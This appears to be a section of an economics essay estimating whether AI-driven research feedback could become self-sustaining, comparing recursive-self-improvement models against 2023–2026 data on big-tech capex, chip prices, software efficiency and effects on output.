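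METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) simplifies the AI Futures model and makes deliberately conservative assumptions. If computing and algorithms keep improving at current rates, AI does more than 99% of AI research by late 2032 in the median run. In most runs, software is 1,000 to 10 million times more efficient by 2035, but research output is only 300 to 3,000 times higher. Continued improvement at current rates is a large assumption, because computing has been growing far faster than the economy and AI would need a growing share of output for another six years to sustain that.

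### Whether the feedback is strong enough now

The models that assume full automation can't say whether the loop is already running away. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists, makes a rough calculation from the current state of AI. It measures capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many test scores in one number. Progress sustains its own acceleration if:

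return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of software growth > 1

The economists set the return to research at 1 because algorithms have tripled in efficiency each year while the number of researchers and the computing for experiments have each roughly tripled too. The last factor is 6.5, based on a comparison of models trained with different amounts of compute. Doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 ECI points, which is equivalent to 6.5 points for each unit increase in its natural logarithm. The middle factor therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point has to make AI research about 15% more productive.

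To estimate how much each point has raised productivity, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. At the start of that period, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that it made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% a point, well short of the 15% threshold. To reach that threshold, staff would have had to become about 12 times as productive over the same period.

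These inputs imply a loop gain of 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56. Even that is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. If AI only doubled productivity, the loop gain is 0.28. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful, so the latest points may have raised productivity more than the first ones did.

The result is also sensitive to the return to research. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 for language models would raise the loop gain to 1.06, just past the threshold. The economists also cite an estimate that algorithms of all kinds improve tenfold a year, which would raise it to about 1.2. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months. If research input is growing much faster than before and progress isn't, the return to research is lower than one. So the calculation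 is decent evidence that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining, but it can't show how far away the threshold is.

Money can make up some of the shortfall. The paper extends its condition to a case in which more capable AI raises output and output pays for chips. Let e be the percentage by which 1% more effective compute raises the money available for chips. If the return to research is 1, chips are two thirds of research costs and data play no part, the condition becomes:

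0.56 + e + ⅔e > 1

The e term accounts for larger training runs, and the ⅔e term accounts for the chips that researchers use. The loop's total passes one when e reaches 0.26. If the money comes from GWP, and 1% more effective compute adds 0.05% to GWP as in the earlier slowdown calculation, then e is 0.05 and the total is only 0.65.

But the paper points out that the output in this loop could also be the revenue of a single AI company. Revenues have roughly tripled each year, while training compute has grown four- or fivefold and algorithms have improved threefold. If better AI caused all of that revenue growth, e is about 0.4 and the total is nearly 1.3. This estimate is generous, since companies also gained customers in other ways and much of their money comes from investors rather than sales. Still, it shows that a company's finances could speed up the loop long before GWP changed noticeably,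 though only while AI's share of output had room to rise.

### Efficient researchers and capable ones

A model that treats research labour as a single number assumes that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Under that assumption, some number of first-year computer science students could have done the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli thinks this is implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing.

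If the numbers of chips and people are fixed, an explosion requires AI to improve in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, AI does a vast amount of work on some tasks, but the tasks that still need people limit progress. If only capability improves, AI can do more and more tasks, but the same chips are spread across them and the AI workforce never grows. Each kind of progress has its own returns, and whether research accelerates depends on the lower of the two.

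Efficiency returns are the simpler to calculate. Efficiency has grown by about 92% a year and the staff of leading companies by 86%, both at continuous rates:

efficiency returns = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

For capability, Tadepalli starts from the time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a growth rate of 193% a year. Software accounts for 46% of that growth, and better chips or more of them for the rest. Longer tasks are rarer, and judging by the 96 tasks that METR timed people on, each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that only people could do before. This gives a factor of 1.31 between growth in the horizon and the rate at which people's share shrinks. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, the value in GATE:

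capability returns = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

Research tasks in this model are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61. Halving the share of tasks that only people can do therefore multiplies the maximum research possible with unlimited AI by 2^(1/(1 − 0.61)), or nearly six.

Both returns exceed one, but the return for efficiency does so only slightly. When Tadepalli varies the inputs over their plausible ranges, both returns exceed one in 49% of draws, only the capability return does in 37%, only the efficiency return does in 7%, and neither does in 7%. The 49% depends on the ranges he chose, so he doesn't offer it as the probability of an explosion. He puts more trust in the finding that efficiency has the lower return, which holds in 80% of draws. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty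 about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together.

The capability figure is more doubtful than that result suggests. It implies that software alone reduces the share of research only people can do by 69% a year. In Jones and Tonetti's estimates, the corresponding share shrank by 4% a year in the computer industry, the fastest case they consider. AI research may well be easier to automate than anything before it, but METR's tasks have a clear end and test of success, and a task such as deciding what a laboratory should work on next lacks both. If tasks of that kind don't become automatable in order of length, capability could be the weaker side after all.

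Tadepalli's model counts only the chips that run AI researchers. It leaves out experiments and training runs, so it doesn't bear on the dispute about computing for experiments. An explosion that the model predicts could still fail for lack of that computing.

### If output growth slowed

Suppose world output grows at 2% a year instead of 3%, and growth in computing also falls by one percentage point. None of these papers models such a slowdown, so the effects below are original estimates made with each model's equations.

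If r is well above one and experiments don't hold research back, the slowdown has a tiny effect. In Chan and colleagues' example, progress becomes ten times faster after 17 months. By then the slowdown has removed about 1.4% of the computing, which delays the tenfold acceleration by roughly five days. A financial crisis that halved the computing available at the start would have a much larger effect. With λ at 1.4, progress would run at 38% of its speed, and the tenfold acceleration would take about 45 months instead of 17.

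When r is below one, progress depends on chips in the long run. Say r is 0.8 and AI does all the research. Research labour grows as fast as chips and software together, so:

g(software) = 0.8 × (g(software) + g(chips)), which gives g(software) = 4 × g(chips)

With chips growing at 22% a year, Davidson's figure for the period after wake-up, software eventually grows at 88%. If chips grow at 21%, software eventually grows at 84%, and about half of that drop appears within four years. When r is 1.39 but experiments have to keep pace with the largest training runs, software grows 2.6 times as fast as chips by the same reasoning, or 57% a year, and the same slowdown in chips lowers that by 2.6 percentage points. Output matters more in these cases than in a runaway loop, but the slowdown still reduces software growth by only a small fraction.

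The forecasts that assume a path for computing fall in between. METR's median date is nearly seven years after the note appeared. If progress slows in proportion to computing, as in the model by Whitfill and colleagues, growth one percentage point lower delays that date by about three weeks. In the AI Futures model, slower growth would delay the runs that fizzle out. A company that needed four times as many chips to reach superintelligence would wait 6.3 years for them at 22% growth and 6.6 years at 21%, almost four months longer.

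An economic slowdown wouldn't by itself change the loop gain in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, because the gain measures how strongly progress responds to AI. The gain would change if investors became less willing to turn better AI into bigger budgets, which would lower e. A slowdown wouldn't change Tadepalli's two conditions either, because they assume a fixed number of chips. But in his model, more chips enlarge the AI workforce just as higher efficiency does. In the 37% of draws where only efficiency falls short, a growing supply of chips could therefore keep research going at a steady pace when it would otherwise slow down. How fast that supply grows depends on how much the rest of the economy can pay.

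## The links measured against data from 2023 to 2026

Most of the money for AI chips passes through a few American companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the AI computing power that Epoch AI could trace at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The first four publish detailed accounts every quarter, so the link from output to spending is the easiest to check.

### From output to spending

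After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure (capex) for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to a Financial Times count published by Tom's Hardware. Most of this pays for servers and the buildings that house them. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the plans the firms announced in late October and gets $720–740 billion. Amazon and Alphabet had each raised their plans by about $20 billion since January. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

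World output was $118 trillion in 2025, according to the World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for World*, and is about $128 trillion in 2026. The four firms' capex therefore went from 0.35% of GWP to 0.57%. As a continuous rate it grew at 58%, of which output growth supplied 8 points and the rising share 50. But about five of those eight points are inflation and exchange-rate movements. Taking them out of both output and capex allows a comparison with what Davidson assumed for chip spending after wake-up:

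| Source of growth | Davidson's assumption | Four firms' capex, 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | 3 points | 3 points |
| Rising share of output | 19 points | 50 points |
| Total | 22% | 53% |

The choice of what to count as capex changes its level but hardly affects its growth rate. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) reports Bloomberg's figures from February, in which the same firms' capex rises from $359 billion to around $650 billion, a growth rate of 59% before adjusting for inflation.

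Capex also pays for buildings, and some of it has nothing to do with AI. Epoch AI's estimates of quarterly AI chip sales are closer to Davidson's variable. The inflation-adjusted annual totals are $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025. That is growth of 113% and then 49%, both far above Davidson's 22%. The comparison is a little unfair to him, since he based his figure on how fast the world could expand total chip production. AI chip sales can grow faster than that for a while by taking over factory capacity from phones and ordinary computers. But that capacity is limited, since sales of all chips were only about $550 billion a year when he wrote, and 22% may turn out to be a decent guess for the years after it runs out.

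AI investment's share of world output is also approaching Davidson's cap faster than he assumed. Goldman Sachs puts total AI investment, not only that of the four firms, at around $1 trillion worldwide in 2026, or 0.8% of gross world product. If that share kept growing at 50% a year, it would reach 10% in about five years, compared with 13 years at Davidson's pace.

Financial analysts instead expect capex by the large cloud companies to rise from 1.4% of American GDP in 2025 to roughly 3% every year from 2027 to 2029, according to the consensus in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok 2026). That would be the constant-shares case from the slowdown calculations, reached at less than a tenth of Davidson's cap. I would not rely on the share staying flat from 2027 to 2029.

 

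The firms' own plans for 2026 totaled about $640 billion in January, 12% less than in October. Fitzgerald reports that the early guidance for 2027 is for another large increase.

### Who pays

Until recently the four firms could pay for all of this out of their profits. In the first nine months of 2025 they took in $401.7 billion in cash from operations and spent $257.4 billion of it, or 64%, on capex, according to the Turkish market report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. In the same months of 2026 they took in $498 billion and spent $496.7 billion, practically all of it, on capex.

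Dividends, share buybacks and debt repayments have to come out of the same cash. Alphabet and Meta stopped buying back their own shares, on which they had spent more than $66 billion in the first nine months of 2025. The same four firms and Oracle also sold $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in nine months, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. That total equals 44% of the four firms' capex, but the share of capex paid for with debt is not necessarily 44%, because the total includes Oracle's bonds and companies also borrow to repay old debt.

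By the third quarter, three of the four companies needed outside money. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which summarises a Financial Times report, puts the combined free cash flow (operating cash less capex) of Alphabet, Amazon and Meta at minus $45.2 billion, down from $36.4 billion a year earlier. Alphabet planned to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion. LaC News24 cites a Bank of America estimate that large cloud companies will have $1,163 billion of capex in 2027 and a cash shortfall of about $163 billion, so investors and lenders would have to fund roughly 14% of the capex.

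Operating cash flow grew at a continuous rate of 21% while capex grew at 66%. If outside investors refused to cover the difference, capex could grow only about as fast as cash flow. None of the models includes a limit of this kind. The 21% rate is by coincidence close to Davidson's 22%, and it is still many times the growth rate of the world economy. Investor sentiment therefore affects AI spending much more at present than a percentage point of output growth does, and it can change quickly. The big technology companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after publishing their third-quarter results.

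Spending might take longer to fall than share prices. At the end of September, Alphabet alone had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, more than all four firms together plan to spend in 2026.

### From research to FLOP per dollar

Epoch AI divides the total performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by the money spent on them. From 2023 to 2025, this performance per dollar rose by 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. As a continuous rate, that is 40% a year, with a range of 31% to 51%. Cotra's report assumed 28%, and Davidson's model starts at a little over 20%. An older Epoch AI study found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years for graphics processors in general and every 2.07 years for those used in machine learning, which are continuous rates of 28% and 33% a year.

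Three years is a short period for this measurement because progress jumps when buyers move to a new generation of chips. FLOP per dollar rose at only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as NVIDIA's Blackwell chips replaced older ones. A longer comparison gives some support to the three-year estimate. NVIDIA's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but delivers about 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore rose 37-fold over nine years, which is again 40% a year.

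With these figures, the accounting identity shows where the growth in computing power came from:

| Growth over the previous year | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI chips | 113% | 49% |
| FLOP per dollar | 21% | 65% |
| Computing power sold | 134% | 114% |

Spending growth more than halved in 2025, but computing power grew almost as fast as before because the new chips arrived that year. Over the two years combined, spending accounted for about two thirds of the growth in computing power.

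It is much harder to tell whether research budgets caused the faster hardware progress. Suppose cumulative chip research grew at 5.4% a year until the start of 2023, and annual budgets then grew at the 17% Davidson assumed for the period after wake-up. With r at 5.2, FLOP per dollar should have grown by an average of 33% a year over the next three years, compared with 28% if cumulative research had kept growing at 5.4%. The 33% figure is just inside Epoch AI's range and the 28% figure is just outside it, so they are far too close to decide between. Research also takes years to reach a finished chip, so the boom probably had little effect on most of the chips sold by 2025.

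Epoch AI uses one representative price for most chips, so its series would miss a shortage that pushed prices up after launch. The rental market shows signs of one. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), by Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga of the Bank of Italy, puts the cost of a rack of 72 advanced NVIDIA chips at about $4.5 million, including its share of the building and cooling. Running the rack costs about $0.2 million a year, so owners who wrote it off over five years would need about $1.1 million a year to cover their costs. Cloud companies list the same rack for rent at $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year. Large customers negotiate discounts, but a gap this wide suggests that demand is well ahead of supply.

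Chips are only one of the scarce inputs. 中国证券报's *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026) reports that the IMF, in its October forecast, warned that the boom has raised demand for power generation, grid connections, cooling, land and skilled workers before AI has brought any broad gain in productivity. In a small example of the effect, Microsoft had the money but spent $5 billion less than planned because deliveries were late.

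### From research to software

Software is the most poorly measured component. Cotra assumed in her report a doubling every two to three years, which now looks much too slow, but estimates of the true rate vary so widely that they are hard to use.

One way to estimate software progress is to track prices. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) collected the cost of running language models on standard tests and found that the price of a given score falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Part of that drop comes from cheaper hardware. Dividing by Epoch AI's figure of a 45% yearly gain in FLOP per dollar, before adjusting for inflation, leaves a factor of about 3.4 to 6.9. This probably still overstates software progress, because AI companies may also have cut their profit margins. It also measures the cost of using a model, while Davidson's framework defines software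 in terms of the cost of training one.

| Estimate | Gain in a year | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption in Bio Anchors | 1.3 times | 28% | 30 months |
| Training algorithms, small scale | 1.5 | 41% | 21 months |
| Training algorithms, largest scale | 2.5 | 92% | 9 months |
| Rate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* | 3 | 110% | 8 months |
| Price of a given test score, less hardware gains | 3.4 to 6.9 | 122% to 193% | 4 to 7 months |
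| Epoch AI, December 2025 | 6 | 179% | 5 months |

Epoch AI's figure in the last row has a range from 1, which would mean no progress at all, to 50.

The choice of software growth estimate affects the total more than anything in the hardware data. Computing power sold grew at an average of 124% a year, continuously compounded, between 2023 and 2025. If software grew at 28% a year on the same basis, effective compute rose about 20-fold over those two years. If software improved sixfold each year, effective compute rose more than 400-fold. A forecaster with exactly the right spending and hardware figures could therefore still be wrong about the total by a factor of twenty.

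This uncertainty carries over to the returns to research. With research inputs roughly tripling every year, the returns are 1.6 under the sixfold estimate and 0.4 under the small-scale one. A runaway software loop requires returns above one, so only the sixfold estimate implies one.

### From AI to output

AI can raise measured output in two ways. Building data centres adds to GDP during construction, as any building work does. Using AI can also let the same people and machines produce more goods and services. The models depend on this second effect, and only it closes the feedback loop in Davidson's model.

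Most of the striking claims about AI and American growth concern the building. Carpinelli and colleagues cite the economist Jason Furman, who attributed 92% of the growth in American demand in the first half of 2025 to information-processing equipment and software. But much of that equipment comes from abroad, and GDP counts only what a country makes itself. After subtracting imports, they get much smaller contributions, in percentage points of annualised growth:

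| | First quarter of 2025 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| US GDP growth | −0.6 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Technology investment, less imports | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Consumer spending | 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

In the first quarter, subtracting imports reduced the contribution from more than one percentage point to 0.3. The economists say technology investment accounted for around 20% of growth over the nine months, though the rounded figures in the table come to about 15%. An analyst quoted in Fortune (2026) similarly attributes 0.3 percentage points of the 2.5% average growth to AI-related sectors.

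Even estimates of the amount of investment differ. Goldman Sachs puts AI investment in the United States at just under $600 billion in 2026, or about 1.8% of GDP. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) puts AI data-centre investment at about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter. Part of the difference probably comes from Juniewicz's method, which counts only computer purchases above their earlier trend.

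Estimates of the effect on GWP should count the whole increase in investment, without subtracting imports, because a server that America imports is part of another country's output. The IMF forecasts that Taiwan's economy will grow by 10.7% in 2026, according to Mint's *IMF raises India's growth forecast for FY27 and FY28*. The four firms' capex rises by about $320 billion in 2026, which is 0.27% of the previous year's GWP. The net effect is smaller if AI projects draw workers and materials away from other investment. Fortune reports that American investment in other kinds of equipment fell by 17% in the last quarter of 2025, but doesn't establish that AI caused the fall.

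There is little evidence that AI has raised production. Studies find that AI makes people faster at particular tasks, but the IMF finds little sign of this in figures for whole economies. Carpinelli and colleagues leave out productivity because they think it is too early to measure. Based on the rental prices above, they argue that new data centres could soon earn as much each year as they cost to build.

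The companies' accounts don't yet show returns this fast. If the four firms' capex in 2025 had paid for itself within a year, it would have added about $300 billion to their operating cash flow in the first nine months of 2026. Cash flow actually rose by $96 billion across all their businesses. Some of the shortfall is unsurprising, since part of that spending replaced old equipment or went into buildings that were not yet open. But the list prices overstate what a typical chip earns.

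Revenue from AI can also rise without anyone outside the industry producing more. When OpenAI rents Amazon's computers to train a model, national accounts can record the rent as investment in research, which raises GDP. If OpenAI pays with money from its investors, that increase in GDP is spending on AI rather than a result of it.

A rough calculation shows that the link from AI to output must have been much weaker than the slowdown calculations assumed. They assumed that 1% more effective compute adds 0.05% to GWP. If effective compute grew at 234% a year between 2023 and 2025 (124% from computing power sold and 110% from software), AI would have added almost 12 percentage points a year to world growth, but the whole world economy grew by only 3.5% in 2025. If AI instead supplied one full point, which is more than any of the evidence above suggests, then 1% more effective compute added only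 0.004% to GWP. With constant shares, the loop gain would then be 0.03, and it would be only 0.11 if AI had supplied all of the world's growth.

In Davidson's simple production function, an effect of 0.004% corresponds to AI doing slightly less than 1% of cognitive tasks. The calculation assumes that firms put every chip to work as soon as it was sold, but they were using many to train new models or had no building ready for them. The result is also a poor guide to later years, because the loop gain rises as AI takes over more tasks. In Davidson's simulations, GWP is growing at only 3.3% a year ten years before full automation, so a small effect today is expected under his model.

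Spending took off before AI's contribution to output was large enough to find in the statistics, whereas in his model the investment boom depended on AI that could readily do 6% of cognitive tasks. Investors have been spending for returns they expect later, as the planner in GATE does, but on a much smaller scale. Worldwide spending of $1 trillion in 2026 is 4% of what that planner spends in 2025.

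### Why the slowdown of 2026 is a poor test

The IMF expects world growth of 3.1% in 2026, down from 3.5% the year before, largely because a war in the Middle East has kept oil above $100 a barrel, according to The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth*. AI spending accelerated anyway, but the slowdown was too small to reveal whether output affects AI. In the constant-shares arithmetic, it takes 0.4 points off the growth of chip spending in the first year, far less than the 13% difference between the two counts of the four firms' capex in 2025.

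AI spending also affects output growth. The IMF credits AI investment with keeping world growth above 3% during the oil shock. A simple comparison of output growth with AI spending would mix this effect with the reverse effect in the models, and there is no obvious way to separate the two in the data. A test would need a large change in output unrelated to AI, followed by enough years for cumulative research to respond, and the period since 2023 has had neither.

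We would learn more about the other half of the loop from a collapse in AI investment. The nearest precedent is the telecoms boom, which Slok says peaked at 1.2% of American GDP in 2000 and then pushed the economy into a mild recession. The IMF has simulated a disappointment with AI in which American stocks fall by 20% and, according to Mint, world output is 1.1% below the main forecast by 2028. If that loss of output were permanent and AI's share of spending stayed the same, effective compute would be set back by about four months. But AI's share would fall in such a slump, and that would probably harm AI more than the loss of output would. The IMF also simulated a more successful AI boom, with more building and earlier productivity gains, in which world output is 0.6% above the main forecast in 2029, an extra 0.2 percentage points of growth a year.
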